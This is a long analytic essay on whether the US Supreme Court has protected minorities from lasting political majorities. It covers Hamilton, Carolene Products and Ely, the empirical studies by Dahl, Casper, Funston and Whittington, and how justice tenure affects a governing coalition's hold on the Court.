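# The record of courts in protecting minorities against lasting political majorities

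## What it means for a court to protect a minority

A constitutional court can set aside laws that conflict with a constitution, and people often defend such courts as protectors of minorities. In a democracy the side with more votes makes the law, so a small and disliked group can lose every election and every vote in the legislature. The argument is that judges who never face the voters are freer to side with that group. Scholars of the United States Supreme Court have argued since the 1950s over whether judges have in fact done so. The answer matters most to a group that lives under a lasting majority, one that expects to keep winning elections and so has little reason to fear becoming the minority itself. Black Americans in the southern states lived under such majorities for most of a century. Humans might one day live under one too, if digital minds (minds that run on computers, whether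 AIs or emulated human brains) came to outnumber them.

### Judicial review and the justices

Judicial review is a court's power to refuse to apply a law or official act because it violates the constitution. The US Constitution does not explicitly grant this power. The classic justification for it is Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion in Marbury v. Madison (1803). The encyclopedia article *Judicial Review* treats Marshall's arguments from principle as weak, and credits long practice and public acquiescence with quieting the dispute. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) calls judicial review "strong" when a court can decline to apply a statute and, through precedent, leave it without effect for everyone. The United States has the strong form.

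The Supreme Court has nine justices. The president nominates each one, and the Senate confirms the nominee by majority vote. Justices serve "during good behaviour", which in practice means until they die or retire, since Congress can remove them only by impeachment. Congress also sets the number of seats and much of the Court's jurisdiction by ordinary statute. The justices choose nearly all of their cases. A party that has lost in a lower court petitions for certiorari, the Court's decision to hear a case, and needs the votes of four justices.

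It matters whether the Supreme Court is reviewing a federal or a state act. When it reviews a federal act, which the literature calls horizontal review, it judges Congress or the president, its equals in the national government. When it reviews a state act, which is called vertical review, a national body overrides a regional majority. Congress and the president can respond to a loss by adding seats to the Court and choosing its next member, which a state legislature cannot do. The president also commands the officials who would have to carry out a ruling against the federal government.

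The law has also treated the states and the federal government differently. In *Barron v. Baltimore* (1833), the Court held that the Bill of Rights did not bind the states, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment reference site. The Fourteenth Amendment, which took effect in 1868, required equal protection of the laws, but only from the states. In *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938), the Court still noted that the Fifth Amendment, which binds the federal government, "has no equal protection clause". The justices later read a similar guarantee into it.

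### The argument for courts as shields

Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 78* (1788) that judges should have life tenure and the power to void laws. He reasoned that a constitution is the people's own act and legislators are only the people's agents, so a law that exceeds their authority is void. In his view, courts must decide when that has happened because interpreting law is their work. He did not think this power was dangerous in the hands of judges, since they command neither army nor treasury and have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". He thought the same weakness made permanent tenure necessary, because a judge who needed reappointment would try to please whoever controlled it.

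Hamilton was concerned with a temporary danger. He wrote of "ill humours" which soon "give place to better information" but which meanwhile bring "serious oppressions of the minor party in the community". In his account, judges block these oppressions until the public calms down. He gave much less reason to expect that judges could protect a minority against a lasting majority, and conceded that they would need "an uncommon portion of fortitude" to resist a violation of the constitution that "the major voice of the community" had instigated. Life tenure also frees judges from politicians only after they are appointed, so a coalition that holds power for twenty years will have chosen many of the judges who review its laws.

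James Madison, Hamilton's co-author in the Federalist essays, doubted that a power independent of the majority would reliably protect minorities. He called it "a precarious security" because such a power might take up the majority's unjust views as readily as the minority's rightful interests. He had hereditary and self-appointed rulers in mind, but the objection also applies to judges. Madison relied instead on a large republic, which would hold so many groups that an unjust national majority would seldom form, even if one faction dominated a single locality.

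The modern form of the argument comes from the Carolene Products case, in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on interstate shipment of skimmed milk with another fat in place of the butterfat. Justice Harlan Stone wrote that judges should presume a rational basis for ordinary economic legislation, but in his fourth footnote he listed three kinds of law for which that presumption might be weaker. The first kind conflicts on its face with a specific prohibition, such as those in the Bill of Rights. The second restricts voting, speech or assembly, which people use to get bad laws repealed. The third is directed at religious, national or racial minorities. Stone suggested that "prejudice against discrete and insular minorities may be a special condition" which disables the ordinary politics that protects other groups. Discrete here means easy to pick out, and insular means cut off from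 possible allies.

Stone expressly left these points undecided, yet the footnote became the standard account of why judicial review exists. Ackerman (1985), in *Beyond Carolene Products*, attributes the footnote's appeal to its timing. A year earlier, the Court had abandoned its long defence of laissez-faire economics against President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, and it badly needed a new reason for striking down laws. Stone's footnote gave it one that sounded democratic. If a state bars Black citizens from voting and its all-white legislature then enacts segregation, a court can defend voiding the segregation law by saying that a fair vote would never have produced it.

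John Hart Ely, then a law professor at Harvard, developed the footnote into a theory. In *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (Ely 1978), he argued that elections protect most voters, because representatives who mistreat them will lose office. But representatives can mistreat a group the winning coalition does not need without losing office, and may even gain by it. Ely therefore argued that courts should keep the channels of political change open and step in for groups that are "habitually outvoted" and treated worse as a result.

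Ely's method was to tie the minority's fate to the majority's. He illustrated it with McCulloch v. Maryland (1819), in which the Court voided Maryland's tax on the operations of banks it had not chartered, which in effect meant the Bank of the United States. The Court left Maryland free to tax the Bank's land on the same terms as all other land in the state. Maryland's landowners would fight a ruinous land tax for their own sake, and this would protect the Bank too. Ely thought judges could enforce such rules better than legislators because judges were "political outsiders".

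That last step is an empirical guess, as Doerfler and Moyn point out in *The Ghost of John Hart Ely* (2022). A court that can void a law harming a minority can also void a law helping one, as the Supreme Court did in 1883 with the Civil Rights Act of 1875. Ely's argument therefore requires judges to protect minorities better, on balance, than legislators do, and life tenure doesn't stop a judge from sharing the majority's prejudices. Waldron adds that legislatures sometimes protect minorities without pressure from courts, and gives the example of the British Parliament's legalisation of homosexual acts between consenting adults in the 1960s. The example is fair, but his case against judicial review assumes a society where most citizens take rights seriously, which may not be true where a minority is despised.

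Ackerman raised a different objection, arguing that even among groups that can vote freely, insularity is usually an advantage. A close-knit group can shame members who leave the work to others and spread word through its own churches and businesses, while people affected by poverty or sex discrimination are scattered and harder to organise. He also insisted that minorities must expect to lose many votes in any democracy. On the footnote's own logic, a court can correct only the gap between what a group gets and what a group of equal size would get if nobody were prejudiced against it. Without prejudice, a group with 12 percent of the population could expect to win fairly often. This justification for protection nearly vanishes for a group with 0.01 percent, because it could expect next to nothing even without prejudice.

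Alexander Bickel, a Yale law professor, named the opposite worry the "counter-majoritarian difficulty" in his book *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962). He argued that when the Supreme Court voids a statute, it defeats the representatives of "the actual people of the here and now", and he called judicial review "a deviant institution in the American democracy". Chemerinsky (2012), in *Online Alexander Bickel symposium*, argues that this claim set constitutional theory on the wrong path for half a century. Friedman, in the same symposium, reports that Bickel had disowned the book's core argument by the end of his career. Lemieux (2005) disputes the picture of courts representing minorities and legislatures representing majorities, because research has found that courts often represent national majorities.

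In *The Will of the People* (2009), Friedman distinguishes the "threat" people see in judicial review, that judges will override the majority, from the "hope" that they will protect constitutional rights. Where minorities are concerned, both depend on judges going against majorities. If the factual objection is right and judges seldom do, judicial review is less of a threat to democracy than Bickel supposed, but it also gives minorities less protection.

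### Which minority

A minority is not necessarily weak. Employers and creditors are minorities too, and Ely notes that fear for the propertied helped inspire the Constitution's safeguards. State and federal courts struck down some 170 labour statutes between 1880 and 1935, according to a count that Waldron takes from the historian William Forbath. Stone's footnote offered a way to exclude such groups from special judicial protection, since property owners had, in Ackerman's words, "ample opportunity to safeguard their own interests" in politics.

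That test is hard to apply because deciding that a group is weaker than it ought to be takes a moral judgement as well as a count of votes. *Polarization, Victimization, and Judicial Review* observes that people guilty of serious crimes may be discrete, insular and powerless without having the claim that a persecuted religious group has. The article also describes both opponents of affirmative action and religious groups with ample political power presenting themselves in court as today's counterpart to Black southerners under segregation. A tally that counts rulings for privileged groups together with rulings for despised ones will therefore make courts seem to protect minorities better than they do.

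### Five questions for a claimed success

A protective ruling is a decision that blocks an official act harming a minority. How strongly such a ruling shows that courts can hold off a majority depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Was there a majority that wanted the harmful policy? Often there was not. Waldron cites the legal scholar Seth Kreimer for the claim that most of the Supreme Court's constitutional decisions concern low-level officials rather than legislatures. A ruling against a prison warden may matter a great deal to the prisoner, but it is poor evidence that the same judges would defy the voters.

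2. Was that majority still in power? A court risks little by striking down a law whose supporters have since lost office. It may also risk little where the majority governs one state and most of the nation disapproves.

3. Did the court block the policy? Stern language in an opinion that leaves the policy in force does not count, and neither does a promise of closer scrutiny in some later case. Stone's footnote blocked nothing.

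4. Did the block last? The losing side can amend the constitution, pass the law again in new words, or wait and appoint judges who will overrule the decision. It can also turn to court-curbing, measures that weaken or punish a court, such as adding judges or removing cases from its jurisdiction.

5. Did it change what happened to people? Courts depend on the executive, as Hamilton admitted, "even for the efficacy of" their judgments. Milligan, in *Protecting Disfavored Minorities* (2016), tells how Black farmers sued the federal government for discrimination and won settlements, from 1999 on, that set records for their total value. Most of the farmers received only minimal cash payments, and the settlements brought no reforms to prevent further discrimination. Even those gains rested on concessions that the farmers had won from Congress and the executive by political organising.

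Only a ruling that passes all five of these tests shows that a court protected people from a majority able and willing to harm them. A ruling that fails one can still do some good, for example by delaying a family's deportation for two years.

### Why the famous cases mislead

Arguments about courts usually rely on a few cases. Defenders cite Brown v. Board of Education, the 1954 ruling against school segregation. Critics cite Dred Scott, which favoured slaveholders, and Korematsu, which upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Lawyers remember all three because they are unusual. *Polarization, Victimization, and Judicial Review* suggests that Brown could be seen as a one-off in which judges finished what the Civil War and Reconstruction had left undone, though the legal profession came to treat it as a model. Dred Scott and Korematsu are no more typical, so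 citing them instead of Brown does not show how courts usually treat minorities.

The larger problem is cases that never reach any list. When the justices deny certiorari, they normally give no reasons, so there is no opinion to study, and the policy continues. Other disputes end earlier, when a lawyer advises a client that a suit would be hopeless. Milligan notes that failed efforts to secure rights are hard to study because their outcome is often "an absence of action", and that scholars of social movements have concentrated on successful ones for the same reason. Imagine that a hundred groups seek the Supreme Court's help, that ninety never get a hearing, and that seven of the remaining ten lose. A textbook might print the three victories and the two most shocking defeats, and its readers would conclude that a minority wins more often than not.

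Some of the missing evidence would favour the courts. Hamilton expected judicial review to work partly by deterrence, because legislators who foresee trouble from the judges will "qualify their attempts". Lists of decided cases omit both the laws that legislators didn't dare to pass and the petitions that the justices turned away, so they can't show how large either effect is. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl at least avoided choosing cases by their fame. He took every federal law the Court had struck down and asked who held power at the time. He concluded that the Court rarely resists a governing coalition for long, meaning the alliance of parties and groups that holds the elected branches, often for decades.

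## How often the Court has struck down federal laws, and for whom

In its first 167 years, the Supreme Court held 86 provisions of federal law unconstitutional, in 78 cases. In *Decision-Making in a Democracy*, Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, examined whether the justices in most of these cases were defending a small group against a tyrannical majority. He took it as common ground in his field that the Court makes policy. Precedent and the constitutional text often leave a question open, so the justices have to choose, and one can ask who gets what from their decisions, and why, just as one would with Congress.

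### How Dahl set up the test

The most direct test would compare each ruling with what most Americans wanted at the time, but Dahl thought nobody could do this for most of the Court's history. Scientific polling was still fairly new in the 1950s, and election results are a poor substitute because one can tell little from a vote for a candidate about the voter's view of any one law. Every law on the list, however, had won a majority of those voting in the House and in the Senate, along with what Dahl took to be the president's formal approval. He called this combination a "lawmaking majority" and treated it as equivalent to a national majority, on grounds he admitted were "somewhat uncertain". The polls that did exist suggested that Congress was not far out of line with the public.

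A lawmaking majority is an imperfect stand-in for a majority of the public. Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting for much of the period, so many members of Congress answered to only part of the public. President Grover Cleveland let the income tax law of 1894 take effect without signing it, yet Dahl counted the ruling against it as a clash with a lawmaking majority. These flaws matter less if the question is whether judges can resist whoever holds national power. In *The Supreme Court and Critical Elections*, which reworks Dahl's data, Funston (1975) points out that a coalition may dominate through wealth, control of the media or force rather than numbers. He expected the Court to reflect the coalition's values in any of these cases.

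Dahl also left out cases reviewing state acts, in which the Court may be siding with the national majority. He reasoned that a democracy with a fairly representative legislature does not need a special court to give national majorities what they want, and that people seldom defended the Court on that ground. Funston went further and thought it "logically impossible" to learn anything about the Court and majority rule from cases on state statutes.

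Excluding state laws makes the test cleaner, but it removes many of the rulings that mattered most to minorities. A Black family in Mississippi in 1950 had more to fear from the state legislature than from Congress. Levinson (2020), in *Mastering the Cases and Delineating the Role of the Supreme Court*, quotes Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who did not think the United States would come to an end if the Court lost its power to void acts of Congress, but thought the Union would be in danger if it lost that power over state laws.

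Dahl's last choice was to sort the laws by their age when the Court struck them down. He expected judges to fail against a determined majority that kept pressing for a major policy, but thought they might succeed against a weak one, which could mean a majority that had lost office, was falling apart or cared little about the law. If the Court strikes down a law within four years of enactment, the majority that passed it may well still be in power, whereas the politicians who passed a twenty-year-old law may have retired long ago.

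About half of the decisions came more than four years after Congress had passed the law, and one in ten came after more than twenty. Dahl at first set aside all the decisions made after more than four years, which left 38 cases. The four-year cut-off is crude, since a coalition can collapse in two years or last for thirty, but it picks out the cases in which the coalition that passed the law was most likely to still be in power.

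### What Congress did next

Twelve of the 38 cases concerned the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of economic relief and reform. Dahl sorted all 38 by how much the policy mattered to the lawmaking majority, then checked whether Congress and the president got the policy anyway. They could do so by passing a new law, amending the constitution, or trying again once the Court had new members.

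| What followed the ruling | Major policy | Minor policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress reversed the Court's policy | 17 | 2 | 19 |
| Congress did nothing | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Other or unclear | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 15 | 38 |

Congress won 17 of the 23 major disputes and did not pursue most of the minor ones. The Court's rulings against federal laws thus tended to survive when the majority had little reason to fight them.

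The six major cases that Congress did not reverse were mostly weak victories for the Court. In one, the Court struck down the codes of fair competition that industries wrote under the National Recovery Administration, a New Deal agency, when the scheme had only three weeks left. Dahl thought Roosevelt was relieved to be rid of it. In two others, in 1921, the Court struck down price controls in a law that ended three days later. In another, it exempted stock dividends from income tax, and Congress responded a year later by taxing the actual income from such stock.

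The remaining two rulings protected people who had supported the Confederacy. Dahl discounted them because the Radical Republicans who had passed the punitive laws were a "rapidly crumbling majority" that ended as a national force with the election of 1876. But the Court decided the first, Ex parte Garland, in 1867, nine years before that election, so it looks more like a defeat for a majority in power than Dahl allowed. The ruling let former Confederates practise law in federal courts without swearing that they had never aided the rebellion. The people it helped had been part of the South's ruling class a few years earlier, so it is a poor model for protecting a group that has always been weak.

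Outside the New Deal, Dahl counted ten cases in which Congress prevailed over the Court on major policy after a reversal. Four of the reversals took less than a year. The other six took much longer, and they came from only three disputes.

The Court struck down the income tax in 1895, and the Sixteenth Amendment restored it in 1913. The Court also struck down a law on compensation for injured longshoremen and harbour workers in 1920 and its replacement in 1924, before upholding a third version in 1932.

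The longest dispute was over child labour. Congress restricted it in 1916, relying on its power over interstate commerce, but the Court struck down the law in 1918 by five votes to four. Congress then tried a tax instead, which the Court struck down in 1922. In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment, but too few states ratified it. Congress passed a new law in 1938, and the Court upheld it in 1941, 25 years after the first law.

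Dahl called this the most effective battle the Court ever waged against national policy-makers. But the Court had help. President Woodrow Wilson had signed the original law, and his own appointee, James McReynolds, cast one of the five votes against it. Congress then tried to get around the ruling with the amendment, which too many states declined to ratify. The quarter-century delay shows what a court can do when a large part of the country supports it, but a despised minority can seldom count on such support.

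### Who gained

The numbers so far cover only who won. Dahl also considered whether judges intervene rarely because tyranny is rare, and defend basic rights when they do intervene, but he found little evidence of this. The Court's rulings in the three long disputes had protected employers and taxpayers, and he asked whether anyone still believed in a natural right to employ children in mills and mines.

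The older laws offered no better evidence that the Court protects minorities. By 1957 it had never struck down a federal law under the First Amendment, which protects speech, religion, the press and assembly. Dahl found "something less than ten" cases that defended basic liberties under the Fourth to Seventh Amendments, which cover matters such as searches, criminal trials and property. He had the impression that the judges and lawmakers had differed little in any of them, and he doubted that these rulings had changed the conditions of liberty by more than "a hair's breadth".

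Dahl contrasted these with about fifteen cases in which the Court had used the constitution's guarantees of liberty to protect a privileged group from a weaker one. In his notes, he lists one that favored slaveholders (Dred Scott), seven that favored white people over Black people, and seven that favored property holders over wage earners and others. The second group includes the Civil Rights Cases of 1883, and the third includes Adkins v. Children's Hospital (1923), which struck down a minimum wage for women in Washington, D.C. Dahl thought these rulings had mattered far more than the other liberty cases, because the opposite policy would have shifted rights and opportunities on a large scale.

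In Wong Wing v. United States (1896), the Court struck down part of an 1892 law that let officials sentence Chinese people found in the country unlawfully to imprisonment at hard labour without a jury trial. Dahl counted it among his basic-liberties cases. He also classed it as minor from the lawmaking majority's point of view, although the sentence was a serious matter for anyone serving it. Congress did nothing to reverse the decision. Twelve of Dahl's fifteen minor cases produced no response from Congress, so on his data judges have the most room to help a minority in cases of this kind. The ruling in Wong Wing gave only limited help, since the government could still deport the same people.

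Dahl concluded that the Court is "inevitably a part of the dominant national alliance", except in short periods when one coalition is replacing another. He compared its power to that of a strong committee chairman in Congress, who cannot defeat his own leadership's main policies but can affect their timing and details. He saw the Court's main task as lending legitimacy to the coalition's decisions. He allowed that the then-recent rulings on Black voting and school segregation might be exceptions.

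### Casper's objections

Dahl wrote at the end of a period in which the Court rarely struck down federal laws. He added only two later cases, from 1946 and 1955, to a government list published in 1936. Such rulings became more frequent almost as soon as his article appeared. Casper (1976), in *The Supreme Court and National Policy Making*, counted 28 cases between 1958 and 1974 in which the Court held federal legislation unconstitutional, more than a third of Dahl's total in about a tenth of the time.

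The beneficiaries had changed too. Seven of Casper's 28 cases protected people facing criminal charges, and five protected Communists or people who received Communist mail. Four concerned people the government had tried to strip of citizenship, and three concerned civilians brought before military courts. Others helped welfare recipients, anti-war protesters and women in the armed forces. One of the 28, Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), was the first ruling to strike down a federal law for violating freedom of speech, which made Dahl's remark about the First Amendment out of date within eight years. But none of the 28 protected a racial minority from a federal law aimed at it.

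These cases weaken Dahl's tally of who gained more than they weaken his claim about power. In 1964, for instance, the Court struck down a ban on passports for members of registered Communist organisations, but the ban had stood since 1950, through the years when anti-Communist feeling was strongest. When the Court did confront a recent law on a major question, the majority again prevailed. In 1970 Congress lowered the voting age to 18 for all elections, and the Court held later that year that it could not do so for state elections. The Twenty-Sixth Amendment reversed the result in 1971.

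Casper also thought Dahl's study was too narrow because it left out state laws. By reviewing what states did, the Court had come to make national policy on legislative districts, school prayer, obscenity, segregation and police conduct. Dahl would have agreed with part of this, since he had written that the Court was most effective when it set limits for officials, agencies and state governments. The disagreement is partly over the study's purpose. Leaving out state laws is a serious error in a measure of the Court's influence, but many of the state cases are irrelevant to whether judges can stop a national majority.

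Statutory interpretation is harder for Dahl to set aside because it concerns Congress directly. Judges can change the effect of a federal law by how they read it, without declaring it unconstitutional. The military draft law exempted religious objectors to war and defined religious belief by reference to a Supreme Being. In United States v. Seeger (1965) and Welsh v. United States (1970), the justices read the exemption to cover men whose objection came from deep moral conviction rather than a traditional faith. These men were a small and often resented group during a war, and the rulings kept some of them out of prison.

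Dahl mentioned that the Court had modified many laws through interpretation, but he did not count them. According to *Court Curbing, Court Reversals, and Judicial Review*, interpretation lets the justices thwart Congress while often keeping "the facade of the legislation". This gives minorities only weak protection against a determined majority, because Congress can usually override the Court's interpretation by passing a clearer statute. It helps most when legislators do not care enough to respond.

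Casper's remaining complaint was that Dahl misread his own evidence, particularly by treating delay too lightly. Dahl counted child labour as a win for Congress because Congress eventually got its law. But a mill worker who was ten when the Court ruled in 1918 was 33 when it gave way. A policy that arrives a generation late has failed the people it was meant for, and a court that can delay a policy that long has real power.

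The same reasoning applies when the delay favours a minority. If judges could hold off a persecuting law for twenty years, many of its targets would live much of their lives in safety, and some could emigrate. Casper is right that such a delay matters a great deal. But the court would have to be willing to use its power that way, and in the six slow reversals that Dahl found, the justices had used it for employers and taxpayers.

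### Funston's test around realigning elections

Funston argued that the justices rarely try to block a lawmaking majority. He thought Dahl, who had argued that they rarely succeed, had been too generous to the Court.

Funston's explanation relied on realigning elections, in which large groups of voters make a lasting switch between parties. The most recent example was the move of working-class voters to the Democrats in the late 1920s and early 1930s. Handberg (1978), in *Judicial Review and the Supreme Court*, describes Funston's account as a lag model. A new coalition wins power, but the old coalition's justices are still on the bench, and they strike down its laws. Within four to eight years, enough of them have died or retired that the Court is again aligned with the governing coalition. If this is right, clashes between the Court and Congress should cluster around realignments and be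 rare at other times.

To test this, Funston took the 168 years from the appointment of Chief Justice John Marshall in 1801 to the retirement of Chief Justice Earl Warren in 1969. He marked off four "critical periods" around realigning elections, which he counted as 32 years in all, and compared the yearly rate of rulings against federal laws inside and outside them:

(rulings in critical periods ÷ 32) ÷ (rulings in other years ÷ 136)

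A result of 1 would mean that realignments made no difference. Funston got 1.2 for all rulings against federal laws. For rulings against laws no more than four years old, he got 3.1, meaning the Court struck down recent laws about three times as often in critical periods as in ordinary years. He did not use Dahl's split between major and minor policies because he thought such distinctions amounted to "definitional sleight of hand". That is a fair warning about Dahl's headline figure of 17 reversals out of 23, which depends on Dahl's own judgement of which policies were major.

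Canon and Ulmer (1976), in a reply also titled *The Supreme Court and Critical Elections*, found mistakes in Funston's figures. He had included cases from both the first and the last election year of each critical period, so his periods lasted nine years rather than eight, and the correct totals were 36 and 132 years. He had also counted one five-year-old law as less than four years old and missed two cases from 1969. Correcting these mistakes lowered the ratio for all rulings from 1.20 to 1.05 and the ratio for recent laws from 3.10 to 2.60.

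A ratio of 2.60 is still large, but Funston admitted that most of the cases in his critical periods fell between 1928 and 1936. According to Handberg, Canon and Ulmer concluded that the data could not rule out there being no difference between critical and ordinary periods. Handberg himself concluded that both Funston's and Dahl's analyses depend on how one interprets the crisis of the 1930s.

The evidence for the lag model is weaker than Funston's first figures suggested. The model could still be right, because a test based on only four realignments could easily miss a real effect. But it has difficulty explaining the child labour rulings of 1918 and 1922, which matter most for the Court's power to delay. These rulings fell outside Funston's critical periods, and he had to list them as exceptions.

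### Whittington's recount

All of these studies depended on official lists of the laws that the Court had struck down. In *Identifying Cases of Judicial Review* (Whittington 2019), the political scientist Keith Whittington found that the lists were incomplete. A government list from 1923 contained 43 cases and left out Dred Scott. Later editors dropped some rulings in which the Court had refused to apply a law to particular facts but had not voided it altogether. They overlooked other rulings because the stakes had been low. Nobody had compiled the cases in which the Court upheld a federal law against a constitutional challenge.

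Whittington (2022) built a new list of cases by searching the full text of every Supreme Court opinion for words that suggested a constitutional dispute over a federal law. He read the roughly 10,000 results and kept the 1,308 cases, from the founding to the middle of 2018, in which the justices had ruled on the limits of Congress's power. The Court struck down a provision or narrowed it on constitutional grounds in 345 of these cases and upheld the law in the other 963. The first ruling against Congress on the list dates from 1794, nine years before Marbury v. Madison.

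The recount gives Dahl mixed support. The Court has ruled against Congress much more often than the old lists implied, but it has sided with Congress in about 74 percent of the cases it decided. Whittington writes in *A New Database of Cases Reviewing the Constitutionality of Federal Laws* (2019) that even in its most activist periods, the Court generally turned away people who hoped to rein in Congress. He describes the Court as a kind of partner of the dominant coalition, sometimes vindicating individuals and minorities but staying "tethered" to the values and interests of elected officials.

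Whittington presented his book *Repugnant Laws* (2019) partly as a test of Dahl's theory. According to Levinson's review, it shows serious flaws in Dahl's argument. Dahl tended to treat a governing coalition as a single actor, but many of those who vote for a law do so as a favour to colleagues or out of party loyalty. A court can therefore strike down a recent law, even one passed by the coalition that appointed its members, if the coalition is not united behind it. The Democrats of the 1890s, for example, were divided over the income tax, so the justices who struck it down had allies inside the party that had passed it.

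The book also finds that most of the rulings against Congress were mundane. They corrected a procedure or settled one litigant's claim, and no important interest lost much. The total of 345 is therefore weaker evidence of resistance to majorities than it seems.

In a passage that Levinson quotes from the book's conclusion, Whittington writes that the Court has rarely stood for "universally embraced and historically enduring political principles", because few such principles exist and Congress rarely violates them. More often, he argues, the justices enforce contested principles that have strong political support at the time, and so do what political leaders want.

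This explanation is discouraging for minorities. A principle that everybody accepts usually protects people without a judge's help, but a despised group most needs a court when its rights are still controversial and few politicians will defend them.

### What changed after 1954

The Court began striking down federal laws much more often in the late 1950s. Dahl's 78 cases come to about one every two years, and Casper's 28 to about five every three years. Handberg reported that the Court averaged nearly two a term in the decade to 1976, and that appointing justices who said they favored judicial restraint had not slowed the rise.

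Before 1937, many of the Court's clashes with Congress were over economic regulation, and the justices often sided with business. After that, civil liberties became much more prominent. Dahl's tally stops in 1957, so it understates what the modern Court has done for individuals.

One later count suggests the overall balance is still poor. In *Rights Enhancing & Rights Rescinding*, Emenaker examined 186 cases in which the Court struck down an act of Congress, and rated each on a scale from enhancing rights to rescinding them. Well under half had enhanced rights. These ratings are contestable because both sides in many disputes can claim a right. For example, someone who regards political spending by companies as protected speech will rate a campaign finance ruling differently from someone who regards spending limits as a safeguard for ordinary voters. Still, the result is a reason not to assume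 that a Court that strikes down more federal laws is more protective of rights.

Congress also seems to override the Court less often than it did in Dahl's data. Emenaker, in *Constitutional Interpretation and Congressional Overrides*, found that Congress later overrode, at least in part, 29.3 percent of the Court's decisions striking down federal acts under Chief Justice William Rehnquist (1986–2005). Dahl's figure was 19 out of 38, or half. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because Dahl looked only at laws struck down within four years of passage, when Congress was most likely to care. Emenaker considered his figure high compared with earlier studies.

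*The U.S. Supreme Court Is Not a Dahlian Court* (2022) argues that Dahl's view of the Court is no longer defensible. There is good reason to doubt that it still fits, because Dahl assumed that cohesive alliances dominate national politics for long periods, as the New Deal Democrats had for most of the 25 years before he wrote. Since the late 1960s, control of the presidency and Congress has often been divided and has changed hands frequently. When the two parties are evenly matched, one of them will defend almost any ruling, and the other will seldom have the votes to reverse it.

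But this is little comfort to a minority living under a lasting majority. The modern Court may have more freedom because no coalition stays in control for long. If one did, the conditions Dahl described would return, and his older evidence would be the better guide to what the justices could do.

### What the counts cannot show

Every count gives each ruling the same weight, so in Dahl's total of 78, Dred Scott counts as much as a dispute over the pay of retired judges. But a single ruling can affect millions of people, so a court could protect minorities in most of its cases and still do them more harm than good, or the reverse. Dahl tried to address this by separating major from minor policies, but he measured how important the policies were to the majority. No one has produced a comparable ranking by importance to the people the laws harmed.

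The counts also start with rulings. To measure how well courts protect minorities, a researcher would do better to start with a list of harmful laws, then find out how many the Court blocked, how quickly, and for how long. Whittington's 963 upheld laws come closer to such a list, but they include routine taxes and regulations as well as laws that singled out a minority, and they leave out laws that nobody challenged.

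Much official mistreatment does not take the form of a statute. Whittington leaves out cases about the conduct of executive officials and lower-court judges unless the power of Congress was at stake, which excludes most of the law on searches and criminal trials. That choice suits a study of Congress, but if the police beat a prisoner and he challenges their conduct in court, the counts omit his case whether he wins or loses.

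The Court may have struck down few federal laws for several reasons. The justices may have agreed with the politicians who passed the laws, or they may have disagreed but upheld the laws because they expected to lose a confrontation. Casper added that the prospect of being overruled by the Court may deter legislators from passing some laws in the first place, as Hamilton had counted on. All three explanations would produce similar totals, but they have different implications for a minority. A court that holds back out of fear might strike down more laws if it were better protected from retaliation, while a court that shares the majority's views would not.

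## Why judges rarely oppose a governing coalition for long

Three things can keep the Supreme Court from opposing a governing coalition for long. The coalition fills vacancies on the Court, the justices can decline to hear challenges to the coalition's laws, and elected officials can threaten a Court that rules against them.

### Waiting for vacancies

Dahl explained his results largely by how often justices were replaced. Up to 1957, a new justice had joined the Court every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to make about two appointments in a four-year term. Dahl observed that presidents are "not famous for appointing justices hostile to their own views", and that the Senate was unlikely to confirm a nominee whose views it strongly opposed. He concluded that the Court's policy views would never stay out of line with the lawmaking majority's for more than a few years.

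Suppose that a coalition wins the presidency and the Senate at a time when none of the nine justices sympathises with it. It needs five appointments for a majority:

5 × 22 months = 110 months, or a little over nine years

Two full presidential terms would bring 4.4 appointments on average, just short of the five a coalition needs for a majority. But few coalitions start with no sympathetic justices. One that already had three would need only two more, which would take less than four years at that rate.

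Luck matters a great deal over such short periods. In Dahl's figures, 55 percent of appointments came within two years of the previous one, but the longest gap lasted 12 years, from 1811 to 1823. If vacancies arose randomly at the average rate he found, a coalition that started with no seats would have about a one-in-three chance of still lacking a majority after ten years.

The calculation also depends on new justices voting as the coalition hopes. They often did not when each party had liberal and conservative wings. Wilson's appointee McReynolds voted to strike down the child labour law that Wilson had signed. According to *Why Liberals and Conservatives Flipped on Judicial Restraint*, Republican presidents in that less polarised period sometimes chose progressive justices, and Democratic presidents conservative ones. The parties have since sorted themselves by ideology, so a president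 today can predict a nominee's votes more confidently.

### Longer tenure and timed retirements

Appointments have become much rarer since Dahl wrote. Nineteen new justices joined the Court between the start of 1970 and early December 2026, or about one every 36 months. At that rate, the coalition in the example would need 15 years to make five appointments, and a two-term president could expect fewer than three.

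For comparison, Brookings' *Changes in Supreme Court appointments* counts 21 appointments from William McKinley through Herbert Hoover (1897 to 1933), or one about every 21 months. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Vacancies During Midterm Election Years (1914-2022)* (2026) counts 54 vacancies between 1914 and 2022, or one every two years. That average hides the slowdown because it combines decades of quick and slow turnover.

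Appointments have become less frequent mainly because justices serve longer. On a court with nine seats, the average time between appointments is roughly the average tenure divided by nine. Dahl's 22 months therefore corresponds to a tenure of 16.5 years, and the recent 36 months to one of 27 years. Harvard Medical School's *Advances in Modern Medicine Affects Supreme Court* reports similar actual tenures of 16.2 years in 1850 and 26 years in 1999. Oliver Wyman's *How Longer Lifespans Are Reshaping the Supreme Court* projects an average of 35 years over the next century.

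| | Average tenure | Time between appointments | Time to five appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl's rate, to 1957 | 16.5 years | 22 months | 9 years |
| Rate since 1970 | 27 years | 36 months | 15 years |
| Oliver Wyman's projection | 35 years | 47 months | 19 years |

Oliver Wyman estimates a 3 percent chance that a two-term president will name a majority of the Court. If vacancies arose at random at Dahl's rate, the chance would be over 40 percent.

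Term limits would reverse most of this change. The Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Term Limits* proposes that justices leave active service after 18 years. With nine seats, there would be an appointment every two years, and a coalition that started with no appointees would have a majority within ten years. In 2026, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse introduced a bill for appointments every two years, according to *Supreme Court Term Limits Cannot Substitute for Court Expansion*, an article by the campaign group Supreme 13. Reformers like the idea because it would keep the Court closer to current opinion. That would be a disadvantage for a minority under a lasting majority, because the judges who took office before the majority formed would leave sooner.

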